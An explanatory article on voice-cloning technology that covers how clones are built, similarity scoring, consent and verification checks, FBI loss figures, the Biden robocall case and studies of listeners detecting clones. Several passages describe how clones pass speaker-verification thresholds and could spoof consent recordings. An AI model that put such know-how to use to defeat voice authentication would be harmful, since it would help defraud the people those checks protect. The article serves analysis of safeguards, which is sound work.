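# Why voice-cloning models may be held back from release, and how consent and voice ownership are checked

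## How a voice is cloned and where a developer can intervene

Voice cloning generates speech that sounds like a particular real person. It is a branch of text-to-speech, the technology that turns written text into spoken audio. An ordinary text-to-speech product comes with a fixed set of voices. A voice-cloning model also takes a sample of a real person's speech, called the reference recording, and generates the audio in that person's voice, whether or not the person ever said the words. Companies sell voice cloning for telephone assistants, narration, dubbing and accessibility tools. It can also be used for fraud, harassment and disinformation, which is why some developers have withheld their models or let customers clone a voice only after a consent check.

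In late 2022 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, built Voice Engine, a model that could clone a voice from 15 seconds of speech. By June 2024 the company had shown custom voices only to a small set of trusted partners, according to its *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024). Two years later, two other teams had published model files that anyone could download to clone voices. *Voxtral TTS* (2026) describes a model from the French company Mistral that needs 3 seconds of speech, and the *VoxCPM2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one that needs about 8 GB of memory on a consumer graphics card.

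### From a recording to a new sentence

*Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial Turkish system from the company PatientDesk AI. It is a good worked example because its developers measured so much of it. They borrowed VoxCPM2's design and trained their own, smaller model. Suppose a customer uploads 20 seconds of someone talking and types a sentence.

An encoder first compresses the recording. Twenty seconds of audio at 16,000 samples a second is 320,000 numbers, which the encoder reduces to 32,000, in 25 frames a second of 64 numbers each. These frames capture the sound of the voice, along with much of the room's acoustics, the microphone's effect on the sound and any background noise.

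Next, a set of rules rewrites amounts in the text, such as "750 TL", as the words a Turkish speaker would say, because Alania-2 cannot process digits. The system then builds a single sequence, with the reference frames between two markers at the start and the text after them. That opening segment contains all the information the model has about the speaker.

The model generates new audio in patches of 0.16 seconds, each made of four frames. For each patch, a language model, the kind of network that predicts the next word in a chatbot, processes the reference, the text and the patches so far. A second network then starts from random noise and refines it in ten steps into the next four frames, guided by the language model's output. The new patch is added to the sequence and the process repeats until a stop signal ends it, after about 19 patches for a three-second sentence. A decoder then turns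 the frames back into sound at 48,000 samples a second. Voxtral TTS goes through the same stages but encodes audio as 12.5 frames a second, each made of 37 whole numbers, one for the content of the speech and 36 for its acoustic detail.

A model can clone the voice of a speaker who was not in its training data. The Voxtral team trained its model on sets of three items: a clip of a voice, the transcript of a second clip, and the second clip itself, which the model had to produce. The VoxCPM2 team built similar sets, pairing clips of the same speaker, as part of a corpus of more than two million hours. The model learns the general skill of speaking like whatever recording comes at the start of the sequence, so it contains no list of people from which a developer could remove a name. To refuse a particular person's voice, the developer has to check the model's inputs or outputs.

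The reference recording does not need a transcript. PatientDesk first ran Alania-2 in a mode that required one, where the model continued the recording as if the speaker had kept talking, and the clones skipped 21.9% of words. When the company switched to using the reference audio alone, the figure fell to 1.7%, with no loss of likeness on clean recordings.

### Instant and fine-tuned clones

A clone made this way is called an instant clone. The recording guides the model's output during generation but doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers set during training).

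A fine-tuned clone does change the model's weights, because the developer trains part of the model further on one person's speech. In its explainer *Voice cloning*, ElevenLabs, which sells both kinds of clone, recommends about 30 minutes of good audio for fine-tuning and says that less than two minutes can be enough for a usable instant clone. The fine-tuned clone performs better when the text calls for a style that the recordings lack. For example, an instant clone made from calm narration may drift from the speaker's voice when it has to sound angry. ElevenLabs accepts samples totaling as little as ten seconds for instant clones.

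PatientDesk fine-tunes on one to five minutes of speech, far less than 30. It trains an adapter, a set of extra weights added to the unchanged model. Training takes 84 to 126 seconds on one data-centre graphics processor, and the whole job takes three to four and a half minutes. The often-repeated "two minutes" for Alania-2 is therefore computing time, not the length of the recording. The adapter is a lasting file that reproduces one person's voice, so the service has to guard it and at some point delete it.

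### Scoring how alike two voices are

Listening tests are slow and expensive, so developers mostly measure likeness with speaker embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed from speech that represent how a speaker sounds. The network that computes them is usually separate from the one that generates speech. Developers train it to give similar lists to recordings of the same person and dissimilar lists to recordings of different people. In *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry* (2026), Chen, Dong and colleagues trained several such networks on 5,994 speakers. Their version of ECAPA-TDNN, a common design also used for Alania-2's scores, produces 192 numbers per recording.

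The standard comparison between two embeddings a and b is cosine similarity:

sim(a,b) = a·b / (|a||b|)

Here a·b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the embeddings had only two numbers each, say a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), then a·b would be 24, each length would be 5, and the similarity would be 24/25, or 0.96. Doubling every entry of b would not change the similarity, because it depends only on the embeddings' directions. It is 1 for embeddings that point the same way, 0 for those at right angles and −1 for those that point in opposite directions.

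Speaker verification, which decides whether two recordings come from the same person, also uses a threshold. The operator chooses the threshold and accepts any pair that scores at or above it. Scores for pairs from the same person vary with the microphone, the room and the speaker's mood, and their range overlaps with that of pairs from different people. Raising the threshold can therefore lower the false acceptance rate by rejecting more impostors, but raise the false rejection rate by rejecting more genuine speakers. The usual single figure for comparing systems is the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the two rates are equal.

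PatientDesk set its threshold at 0.45 after a trial with 13 consenting speakers. Saygili and colleagues report that, at this threshold, the check accepts 0.45% of impostor pairs, or about 11 of the 2,460 pairs of different speakers, and rejects 0.5% of genuine readings. The second figure is less reliable. There were only 84 genuine pairs, so a single failure would be 1.2%, and 0.5% cannot be a simple proportion of those pairs. A bank would probably want a stricter threshold. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, set their threshold to accept one impostor in 10,000.

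Alania-2's clones can be set on the same scale:

| Compared with a genuine recording of the speaker | Similarity |
|---|---|
| A different person reading aloud (one live test) | 0.20 |
| Instant clone speaking Turkish, made from an English recording | 0.41 |
| *Threshold for accepting a reading as the owner's* | *0.45* |
| Instant clone from 5 seconds of reference audio | 0.56 |
| Instant clone from 20–30 seconds | 0.64–0.67 |
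| Fine-tuned clone | 0.77 |

Increasing the reference audio from 5 to 20 seconds produces a real gain. So does fine-tuning, compared with an average of about 0.65 for the same four speakers' instant clones. Differences within the 20–30 second range are too small to interpret, since Saygili and colleagues advise against reading much into gaps below about 0.05. With 60 seconds of reference audio, the speech breaks down so badly that a speech recogniser gets 47% of the characters wrong, and with 120 seconds it gets 90% wrong. More training speech doesn't always raise the score either. One speaker's adapter trained on 580 seconds scored 0.68, while another trained on 78 seconds of the same person scored 0.72. The score therefore seems to depend partly on the recording as well as the voice, because the shorter recording came from the same session as the test audio.

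In the table, an average clone made from five seconds of audio scores above the 0.45 threshold that PatientDesk uses to recognise a voice's owner (assuming that the check runs on the same embeddings, which seems likely). This doesn't mean 0.45 was a mistake. The false acceptance rate counts other people speaking in their own voices, whereas a clone is built to score like the target. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned three cloning systems on 20 minutes of speech from each of 50 Mandarin speakers and tested the clones against their strict threshold. Between 43% and 83% of the clones passed, depending on the system.

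These numbers apply only to the embedding model that produced them. *CLEAR* (2025), a paper on an English cloning model, reports that clones from the same three systems score 0.59 to 0.66 with one embedding model and 0.950 to 0.958 with another. A threshold of 0.45 would probably let nearly anyone through if it were used with the second model. *An Exploration of ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector Speaker Representations in Zero-shot Multi-speaker TTS* (2025) scores the same synthetic speech with four embedding models and cautions against comparing values between them.

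The choice of embedding model can even change which group of speakers appears to be cloned more closely. *No-Shot Text-to-Speech* (2026) examined how well cloning systems reproduce queer and transgender voices. For the system ZONOS, one embedding model scored the clones of these speakers as closer to the originals than the clones of other speakers, another scored them as less close, and a third showed no difference.

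A high similarity score also does not mean that people hear a likeness. Chen and colleagues compared similarity scores with listeners' ratings of 16,905 pairs of different speakers. Across 35 trained models, the correlation between a model's equal error rate and its agreement with the listeners was +0.07, effectively zero. They did not test clones, so the result does not show that clones with high scores sound wrong. But it weakens the case for choosing the most accurate verifier and treating its score as a substitute for listeners' judgments.

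### Where a developer can act

A developer can intervene at five points in the path of a request, and the first is access to the model. Under Microsoft's *MAI Voice 1 Model Card*, customers must apply for approval before they get the cloning interface. OpenAI now limits cloning from recordings to eligible customers, although any customer can create a voice from a written description. Every later control depends on this one, because someone who runs open weights on their own machine can skip the developer's checks.

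The strictest way for a developer to control the reference recording is to supply it instead of accepting uploads. In November 2023 OpenAI released a text-to-speech service that ran on its cloning model, Voice Engine, but offered only six preset voices, each made from a 15-second sample by a professional actor. Developers worldwide could therefore use the model but not clone anyone with it. A service that accepts uploads can compare them with other evidence. OpenAI's current service, for example, rejects a sample if the speaker does not match the person on the consent recording.

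A voice-cloning model generates the same audio whether or not the speaker has consented, so any consent check is a separate step that the developer adds before the model runs. The developer also decides how strict that check is.

A developer can also filter the text that users ask the model to speak. *CLEAR* lists limits on the length and content of generated speech among its planned safeguards. But harmful requests are hard to detect from the words alone, because a sentence like "I've lost my phone, ring me on this number" is harmless in itself but can deceive a parent who hears it in their daughter's cloned voice. PatientDesk uses a narrower filter, which blocks any sentence that its service is currently using to test whether a speaker is present.

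The remaining place to intervene is the output, which a developer can label, watermark or monitor. OpenAI reported using both watermarking and monitoring for Voice Engine. Alania-2 marks every response as AI-generated, but only in the headers, the technical data sent with the audio over the network, so the label is lost when someone saves the audio and forwards it. The company behind Alania-2 does not yet watermark the audio.

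### Whose yes, and when

Services use the word "consent" for three claims that need quite different evidence.

A developer can ask the user to attest that the speaker has consented, often by ticking a box. This consent attestation establishes only that the user made the statement. Saygili and colleagues acknowledge that Alania-2's instant clones have no other safeguard against misuse. The voice company Speechify used to accept a typed name and email address as its record of consent. According to its *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent*, Speechify switched off that field for every customer on 23 September 2026, in favour of a challenge to the speaker.

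A developer can go further and ask for evidence that the speaker agreed. OpenAI asks for a consent recording, in which the speaker reads a set sentence declaring that they own the voice and agree to its use. The upload fails if the speaker departs from the script. The recording alone would show only that somebody agreed, so it has to be compared with the voice sample to link the consent to that voice. Microsoft's *Add voice talent consent to the professional voice project* likewise describes using the statement both to record consent and to verify that its speaker is the person in the training data. But an audio file doesn't prove when it was made or that a person spoke it. An impostor could use another model to generate the set sentence in a cloned voice, and the pass rates that Hong and colleagues measured suggest that a voice match would often miss the fraud.

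The remaining claim, that the speaker is the person present now, requires a live challenge, in which the speaker must read a new sentence aloud within a time limit. This does not establish consent, because someone can read a sentence without knowing what it will unlock, so PatientDesk collects the statement of consent separately. Nor does it establish who owns the voice being cloned. ElevenLabs acknowledges that its own verification shows that the requester took part but cannot guarantee that the uploaded recording is the requester's. PatientDesk requires the live reading only for fine-tuned clones, reasoning that these reproduce a voice closely, and accepts the user's word for instant clones.

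## Estimating the harm that cloned voices do

How strict a consent check should be depends partly on how much harm people do with cloned voices when nothing stops them. That harm is hard to estimate because nearly all the crimes involved are older than voice cloning, and most official statistics group crimes by type, regardless of the tools used. An estimate should therefore start with what a cloned voice adds to each crime.

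### What a clone adds to older crimes

In a distress call, a stranger convinces someone that a relative is hurt, in jail or kidnapped and needs money at once. The older version relied on a bad line, a sobbing voice and a grandparent who guessed a name. With a cloned voice, the victim can recognise the relative without guessing. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) describes a call to a mother in Martinez, California. A man claimed that a drug cartel had her 37-year-old daughter, then played what sounded like the daughter panicking and apologising. The mother followed his orders for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico, while her daughter was at work. The evidence that the voice was cloned is that the mother recognised it, but a terrified parent might also have mistaken an actress for her daughter.

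Fraudulent payment orders usually arrive by email, from someone posing as an executive or a supplier. A careful employee who doubts the email may ask to speak to the boss, and a cloned voice defeats that precaution. In 2024 a finance worker in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup suspected phishing, but paid out about $25.6 million after joining a video call on which the chief financial officer and all the other colleagues were fake. Nobody knows how much the voices persuaded the worker and how much the faces did. Calling the executive back on a known number would still have exposed the fraud, because a clone doesn't give the criminal control of the phone line.

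Some banks let customers log in by voice, using speaker verification. A clone then has to fool software, and unlike an ordinary recording, it can speak whatever phrase the bank asks for. In laboratory tests, between 43% and 83% of Hong and colleagues' fine-tuned clones passed a strict threshold. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of harms from synthetic voices, cites earlier research in which synthetic speech got past the voice checks of WeChat and Amazon Alexa.

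There is much less evidence that criminals use cloned voices to get past banks' voice logins and empty accounts. Sharma and colleagues treat this as a general threat, but none of the incidents they recount is a theft of this kind. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, includes about 4,700 complaints of account takeover, with losses of $359.7 million. But the FBI's accompanying warning is about criminals who pose as the bank's support staff. Customers may be easier to fool than the bank's software. However, a customer whose account was emptied through a voice login might never learn how the thief got in.

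In politics, a cloned voice makes an invented quotation look like evidence. Before Argentina's presidential election, viral videos used fake audio of the footballer Lionel Messi endorsing Javier Milei. Someone posing as the Ukrainian diplomat Dmytro Kuleba held a live video call with US Senator Ben Cardin, and raised suspicion only by asking charged questions about American elections.

False endorsements use cloned voices in a similar way. Advertisers could always misuse a person's photograph, but a clone delivers the sales pitch in that person's own voice. Scammers used tools from HeyGen and ElevenLabs to make several online creators appear to promote products they had never endorsed. These fakes only have to fool strangers who know the voice from recordings, so they can probably be cruder than one meant to fool the person's mother. They harm both the buyers and the person whose voice is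 cloned.

Cloned voices attract harassers because the target seems to be the one speaking. Sharma and colleagues describe trolls who cloned the voices of voice actors from public recordings and posted clips of the clones reading out home addresses, along with racist abuse. One of the actors deleted their X account. In Baltimore, police arrested a school's athletic director for allegedly faking a recording in which the principal made racist and antisemitic remarks. Neither case would add much to an estimate based on financial losses.

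### What the FBI's $893 million contains

For 2025, the FBI published figures on AI-related complaints for the first time. There were 22,364 of them, with losses of $893,346,472. They made up 2.2% of all complaints (about a million) and 4.3% of all losses ($20.9 billion).

The FBI applies the "AI Related" label to any complaint that refers to artificial intelligence, so the $893 million is not the cost of deepfakes or cloned voices alone. The label covers a victim who thought a scammer's messages read like a chatbot's as well as one who heard a relative's cloned voice. Presumably it also covers someone who paid for a fictitious AI trading program.

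| Complaints that mention AI | Number | Reported losses | Share of the $893m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0m | 70.7% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3m | 3.4% |
| Confidence and romance fraud | 626 | $19.0m | 2.1% |
| *Distress calls, which the FBI groups with these* | *not given* | *just over $5m* | *0.6%* |
| Employment fraud | 691 | $12.6m | 1.4% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1m | 0.8% |
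| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9m | 0.3% |
| Harassment and stalking | 763 | $1.4m | 0.2% |

Distress calls are the only entry that the FBI defines by voice cloning, and they account for about 0.6% of the total.

Investment fraud accounts for most of the losses. In these cases, the FBI mainly describes scammers using AI to hold thousands of differently worded text conversations at once. It also mentions "investment clubs" that advertise with generated videos and voices of celebrities and chief executives. Some of the $632 million therefore involved clones, but the figures don't show how much. All investment clubs, with or without AI, cost victims about $160 million in 2025. Even if every one had used a cloned celebrity, they would account for only about a quarter of the $632 million.

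The FBI calls the fraudulent payment orders described above "business email compromise." The bureau again lists AI-written emails first and cloned voices second. The average loss across the 135 complaints is about $224,000, but the total is unstable because it comes from so few cases. One more loss the size of Arup's would have nearly doubled it. In employment fraud, a job applicant disguises their voice in an online interview, usually to get inside a company's network, so the money lost is a poor measure of the damage.

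Even if a cloned voice featured in every AI-related complaint of payment fraud, confidence fraud, employment fraud and government impersonation, the losses would come to about $69 million, or under 8% of the headline figure. A much larger estimate would require assuming that cloned voices also featured in some of the investment cases.

The shares are also approximate because the FBI's rows for AI-related complaints add up to less than the total. Each complaint has exactly one crime type, so the rows should match the total, but they come to 13,496 complaints and about $799 million. That is 8,868 complaints and $95 million short, and the FBI doesn't explain the difference in its tables.

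### Victims who don't know, and victims who don't report

Victims can mention AI only if they suspect it, and people often fail to notice a cloned voice. Investment fraud cost more than $8 billion overall, but complaints that mention AI account for only $632 million of that. The FBI argues that victims' failure to notice AI explains the gap, but the gap would look the same if most of these scams had used no AI. A better clue is a Gallup survey, reported by Arshad, which found that 12% of the scams people described involved AI or a deepfake, several times the share in the FBI's complaints. That figure also depends on what victims believed, though, and someone who has read about voice cloning may blame it for a call that a human actor made.

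Many victims also never file a complaint, perhaps because they feel foolish or expect nothing to come of it. The mother in Martinez did go to the police, but she doesn't expect her money back. People who hang up before losing anything have even less reason to report the call.

The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) tries to correct for this by multiplying the FBI's figures by about 7.1. The multiplier comes from a 2017 government survey in which about 14% of fraud victims had reported the crime to law enforcement (1 ÷ 0.14 ≈ 7.1). This raises the $893 million to a "true cost" of $6.3 billion. The federation calls this conservative because some studies find reporting rates of 4–5%, which would imply multiplying by 20 to 25.

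This method assumes that unreported frauds cost as much on average as reported ones. They probably cost less, since a person who has lost their savings has more reason to report it than one who has lost $200. As a rough check, Gallup's survey put Americans' losses to scams in 2025 at about $68 billion, less than half of the federation's $148 billion for all online scams and crimes. The federation's inclusion of business losses explains part of the difference, but its estimate for the largest such item, business email compromise, is only about $22 billion.

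A more basic problem for voice cloning is that the multiplier corrects for victims who don't report a fraud, but not for those who report one without realising that AI was involved. It also leaves the mix of crimes unchanged, so about 71% of the $6.3 billion is still investment fraud. Applied to the distress calls alone, the federation's multiplier gives about $36 million, and a multiplier of 25 gives $125 million. Those figures are better starting points for deciding whether to release a model, though every doubt about the original $5 million applies to them too.

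### The V.O.I.C.E. taxonomy

Cloned voices do harm that dollar totals leave out, such as when a voice actor leaves social media or a principal's community believes a fake recording. Sharma and colleagues catalogued such harms alongside financial ones by searching the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, and reports from the Federal Trade Commission and the FBI's complaint center. A search for terms such as "voice" and "clone" produced 734 incidents. The researchers read each one and kept the 569 that concerned synthetic voices and had an identifiable victim or effect. The largest group of victims was the general public, with 235 incidents, followed by high-profile individuals with 150, celebrities with 112 and voice actors with 61.

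They added 2,221 posts and comments from Reddit, and 1,067 reports that 187 people in the United States submitted through a website. Two researchers independently labelled the risks in a fifth of each source, then divided the rest between them. Their agreement on the shared fifth, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The final list has 82 risks in six categories: privacy and safety, authentication and espionage, the integrity of information, individual rights and labour, platform governance, and psychological and social harm.

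The danger of a cloned voice depends on whose voice it is. Politicians and celebrities mostly face impersonation. Voice actors risk losing their livelihood when a company builds a synthetic voice from an audition or an old performance. Two actors have sued the company Lovo, alleging that it obtained their recordings under false pretences and sold clones of their voices. Having little audio online offers little protection, because scammers can phone someone to record them. Ordinary people also have to rely on a platform's complaint form to get a clone removed, without the lawyers that celebrities have.

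Sharma and colleagues say explicitly that they don't claim to measure how common or severe each harm is, and the numbers shouldn't be read that way. More than half of the 187 people were voice actors, some of whom the researchers reached through a professional association, so worries about work were bound to feature heavily. The 1,067 reports also include fears, such as that of a YouTuber who wrote that nothing had happened yet but that misuse was sure to come. Some of the database entries are not crimes, such as an agreement that lets actors license replicas of their voices to game studios. The taxonomy works better as a checklist, because a developer who has thought only about fraud will find dozens of other items on it.

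### The Biden robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, thousands of voters received a robocall (an automated call that plays a recording) in what sounded like President Biden's voice. The case is unusually well documented because the culprit talked to investigators and kept his emails. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, set out the details in its *Forfeiture Order* (2024).

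Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script and emailed it to an acquaintance, a New Orleans magician, at 8:57 on the Saturday morning. The magician made the audio with ElevenLabs' software and sent back two versions at 10:13. Kramer's father paid $150 for the work. In the recording, the fake Biden dismissed Republican tactics as "a bunch of malarkey" and urged Democrats to save their vote for November, as though they could not vote in both elections.

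Kramer also had the caller ID display the mobile number of a former state party chair, who was helping to run a write-in campaign for Biden. He got the number from campaign finance records. On Sunday evening a company called Voice Broadcasting placed 9,581 calls. Confused voters began ringing the former chair at about 6:17 p.m., while calls were still going out. The former chair left dinner to deal with it and reported the calls to the state attorney general the next morning.

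Investigators traced the calls within weeks by following the phone companies' records, although Kramer had told the magician that nobody could trace a call with a false number. An industry group identified Lingo Telecom as the company that had put many of the calls on the network. Lingo pointed to its customer, Life Corporation, which pointed to Voice Broadcasting, a company under the same ownership whose client was Kramer. The magician went public on 23 February, and Kramer admitted responsibility three days later. The voice security company Pindrop identified ElevenLabs' software from the audio, but that would have led investigators only to the tool, not to Kramer.

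The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for the false caller ID. It set the fine at $1,000 for each of 3,000 calls it had verified, then doubled it because of the gravity of the offence. It treated the cloned voice as evidence that he meant to deceive, but the law he broke applies regardless of what a caller says or what voice is used. Lingo settled for $1 million.

Ramer (2025), in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, reports that the jury acquitted Kramer of all 22 criminal charges. Kramer described the call as a warning about AI. His defence argued that the primary was an unsanctioned straw poll, that the message never gave Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate. Kramer said he wouldn't pay the FCC.

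Kramer lost a civil case in which he never appeared. In the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), a magistrate judge proposed awarding $7,500 to each of three voters. According to the League of Women Voters, one of the plaintiffs, the final judgment awarded the voters damages and permanently barred Kramer from running such campaigns nationwide.

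On 8 February 2024, less than three weeks after the calls, the FCC published *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024). The ruling confirmed that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, so a caller who uses one generally needs the recipient's prior consent. This holds even when a live agent operates the voice, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024).

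The ruling does less about cloning than its publicity suggested. It requires the consent of the person who answers the phone, but not of the person whose voice is cloned. It also did not close a gap that Kramer had used, because the act already covered prerecorded messages, including any recorded by a human impressionist. The New Hampshire court later found Kramer liable under the act, though on allegations that he had not contested.

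The ruling's legal basis has also weakened. The law firm Troutman expects defendants to challenge it after a 2025 Supreme Court decision, since they can argue that a generated copy of a real person's voice is not "artificial". Covington reports that in February 2026 a federal appeals court rejected a related FCC rule that required written consent for prerecorded marketing calls.

Despite this documentation, nobody knows how many people the call kept from voting. The three voters who sued all realised it was fake, and they voted. The recorded harms are the money and staff time the League of Women Voters spent correcting the message, and the two days the former party chair lost.

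### What a count of incidents leaves out

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know which models criminals used, but incident records rarely include this. Sharma and colleagues listed the tool as "unknown deepfake technology" in most of the incidents they collected. The FBI's label covers AI of any kind, so its totals don't distinguish commercial services from open weights run on a laptop, or clones made from three seconds of audio from those made by fine-tuning.

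Knowing which tool made a fake does not show whether withholding that tool would have prevented the harm. The magician used ElevenLabs, but if ElevenLabs had refused to clone Biden, he could have tried another service or a free program such as Tortoise-TTS, which dates from 2022. Kramer could also have hired an impressionist. OpenAI was withholding its own cloning model at the time, which did not prevent this call. On the other hand, the fake took 76 minutes to make and cost $150, and Kramer had approached the magician only two or three days before the calls went out. A refusal, or a few hours of struggling with worse software, might have ended a scheme put together that quickly.

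Incident records also give lopsided evidence about the effects of withholding a model. They may include frauds that criminals committed with a second tool after a first one refused, but they cannot include frauds that criminals abandoned because a model was withheld, since those have no victim to file a complaint.

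## Testing whether people or software can detect a clone

A developer might worry less about releasing a cloning model if listeners or software could detect a clone. Researchers have tested both, and the results depend a good deal on the task and the audio used in the test.

### Is it real, and is it the same person?

A listening test can measure how well people tell real voices from synthetic ones, or how well they judge whether two recordings come from the same person. These are different skills. A mother may recognise her daughter's voice in a clone and still notice that it sounds artificial. A scammer posing as a relative mainly needs the listener to believe the voice is the relative's, since few people who think they recognise a family member go on to question whether the voice is synthetic. If the scammer uses a synthetic voice to pose as a bank clerk the listener doesn't know, the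 voice only has to sound human.

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, put the two questions to separate groups. They used recordings of 220 American speakers, each answering 32 prompts, and cloned each voice with ElevenLabs' instant cloning tool from the speaker's answers to two of the prompts. Each clone then spoke the words of that speaker's other answers. The clips averaged about five seconds.

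In the identity task, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips with different words and decided whether the speaker was the same. Nobody told them that some voices might be artificial. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median listener answered "same person" 83% of the time, compared with 100% for two real clips of one person. For pairs of different people, whom the researchers had matched for similar voices, the median was 11%, so listeners were not simply answering "same" to everything.

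In the other task, 300 listeners heard one clip at a time, half of them cloned, and chose between "real" and "AI generated". They correctly labelled 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. No listener did both tasks, although *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) attributes both sets of results to the same listeners. That attribution would suggest that people often sense a fake and accept the identity anyway, but the experiment can't show this.

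Listeners were more accurate with longer clips and with unscripted speech. In a follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips, 77% for unscripted ones and 83% for clips that combined the two. Barrington and colleagues suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking and asking open-ended questions. This seems sensible, though the follow-up was too small to separate the effect of length from that of spontaneity. The "unscripted" clones were generated from transcripts of spontaneous speech, which may have made them easier to detect.

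### Real voices that sound fake

*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) reports a bleaker result with the same cloning tool. The team, from Queen Mary University of London and University College London, cloned 40 speakers from about four minutes of speech each and played the clones, mixed with real recordings of the same speakers, to 50 British listeners. The listeners judged 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices to be human. In a repeat with 50 new listeners and a wider mix of voices, the figures were 70% and 72%. The difference between clones and real voices was not statistically significant in either test.

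Raw percentages like these mix skill with habit, since some people call nearly everything human. Researchers therefore use a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of real voices that a listener calls human, F is the share of fake voices they call human, and z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. A listener who calls real and fake voices human equally often scores 0, whether that is 20% of the time or 90%. Lavan and colleagues' listeners averaged 0.10 in one experiment and 0.13 in the other. The average scores in Barrington and colleagues' test work out to roughly 0.7.

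Much of that gap probably comes from how the two teams prepared their audio. Lavan and colleagues removed background noise, breaths and hesitations from both the real and the cloned clips, and regenerated any clone with an obvious flaw. Barrington and colleagues left such sounds in. Every listener correctly classified six of their recordings, all of which were real and contained mouth clicks, "ums" and audible background noise. Lavan and colleagues' polished clones are realistic, because a scammer can also discard a flawed clone. But a call from a real relative would still include breaths and hesitations, so an ordinary listener probably has slightly more evidence than the listeners in that study did.

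Lavan and colleagues' listeners found AI voices that don't copy a specific person much easier to spot than clones. They called only 41% of these generic voices human, compared with 81% of real voices. The headline of Queen Mary University of London's press release, *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices*, therefore fits the clones but not AI voices in general.

The same real recordings scored 81% in that experiment but 62% when the other half of the clips were clones, so good fakes seem to make people doubt real speech.

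Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, found a similar pattern in a much larger test, an online game in which 1,768 players made 35,532 judgments on speech from 138 systems. Players of a 2021 version recognised 72.9% of fakes and 72.7% of real clips. In the new version, players recognised 71.2% of fakes but only 64.1% of real clips. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of all recordings. I think the clips themselves explain some of the drop, since the real speech came partly from collections that postdate the first game.

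The steady figure for fakes is also an average across old and new systems. For commercial services it was 61.3%, almost the same as Barrington and colleagues found.

Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, played Lavan and colleagues' clips to 172 people aged 18 to 30, who could hear each clip only once. The listeners got 54% right, with a d′ of 0.20. This is significantly above chance, because a larger sample can reveal a smaller ability, but it is only four more correct answers per hundred than guessing would give. Listeners were almost as confident when they were wrong, averaging 3.74 out of 5, as when they were right, averaging 3.83.

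Advice about what to listen for also has weak support. In Ivory and colleagues' test, people who said they had paid attention to breathing did slightly better, but Lavan and colleagues had already edited the breaths out of those clips. In Barrington and colleagues' test, the worst performers often used breathing as a cue.

### Familiar voices, telephones and older listeners

None of these listeners knew the speakers well. Familiarity with a voice might help people detect a clone, but it didn't make detection easy in one study of 102 people. They judged a clone of a university professor whose voice they knew, and recognised it as a clone only 37% of the time. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) reviewed this study and 11 others, and five of the 12 put accuracy between 60% and 80%. The 37% is less poor than it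 would be in a test with two possible answers, because the listeners could choose from five, including "no idea".

There is some evidence that people notice flaws in clones of a friend's voice. In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, researchers cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other. Friends rated the clones as about as trustworthy as real recordings or less so, while strangers tended to rate the clones as more trustworthy. But the participants were rating their impressions of a voice, not trying to identify clones.

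The experiment in *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) comes closest to a real distress call. The researchers recruited seven pairs of relatives or friends, cloned one person's voice and staged a scam call to the other from what appeared to be a trusted number. They describe the combination of voice and number as highly persuasive. Seven pairs are too few to establish a success rate, and the familiar number must have made the calls more convincing. The only immediate defence the participants saw was a family code word, which, like calling back on a known number, doesn't depend on anyone hearing that the voice is cloned.

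A traditional telephone line also carries little sound above 3,400 hertz, where clues to synthesis might lie. Herrmann and Cui (2025), in *Impaired Prosodic Processing but Not Hearing Function*, tested this with 118 adults, about half of whom heard sentences with everything above 4,000 hertz filtered out. The filter made no significant difference to how well listeners told human from synthetic speech. Adults between 54 and 79 mistook synthetic speech for human more often than those between 22 and 38, with or without the filter. A second experiment linked part of this age gap to difficulty in hearing emotion in a voice.

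However, Herrmann and Cui used Google's generic WaveNet voices, which are easier to spot than good clones. Barrington and colleagues found no effect of age among listeners aged 18 to 77. Perhaps nearly everyone is so poor at recognising clones that age makes little difference.

Hearing a scam script doesn't seem to help listeners spot an AI voice either. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 people judged 16 clips of fake bank, tax, lottery and prize calls, half of them AI-generated, and got only 37.5% of the answers right. A score below 50% probably reflects the clips more than people's general ability to detect AI voices. The clips used only two human speakers and two AI voices, and the humans read out "ums" that the researchers had written into the script.

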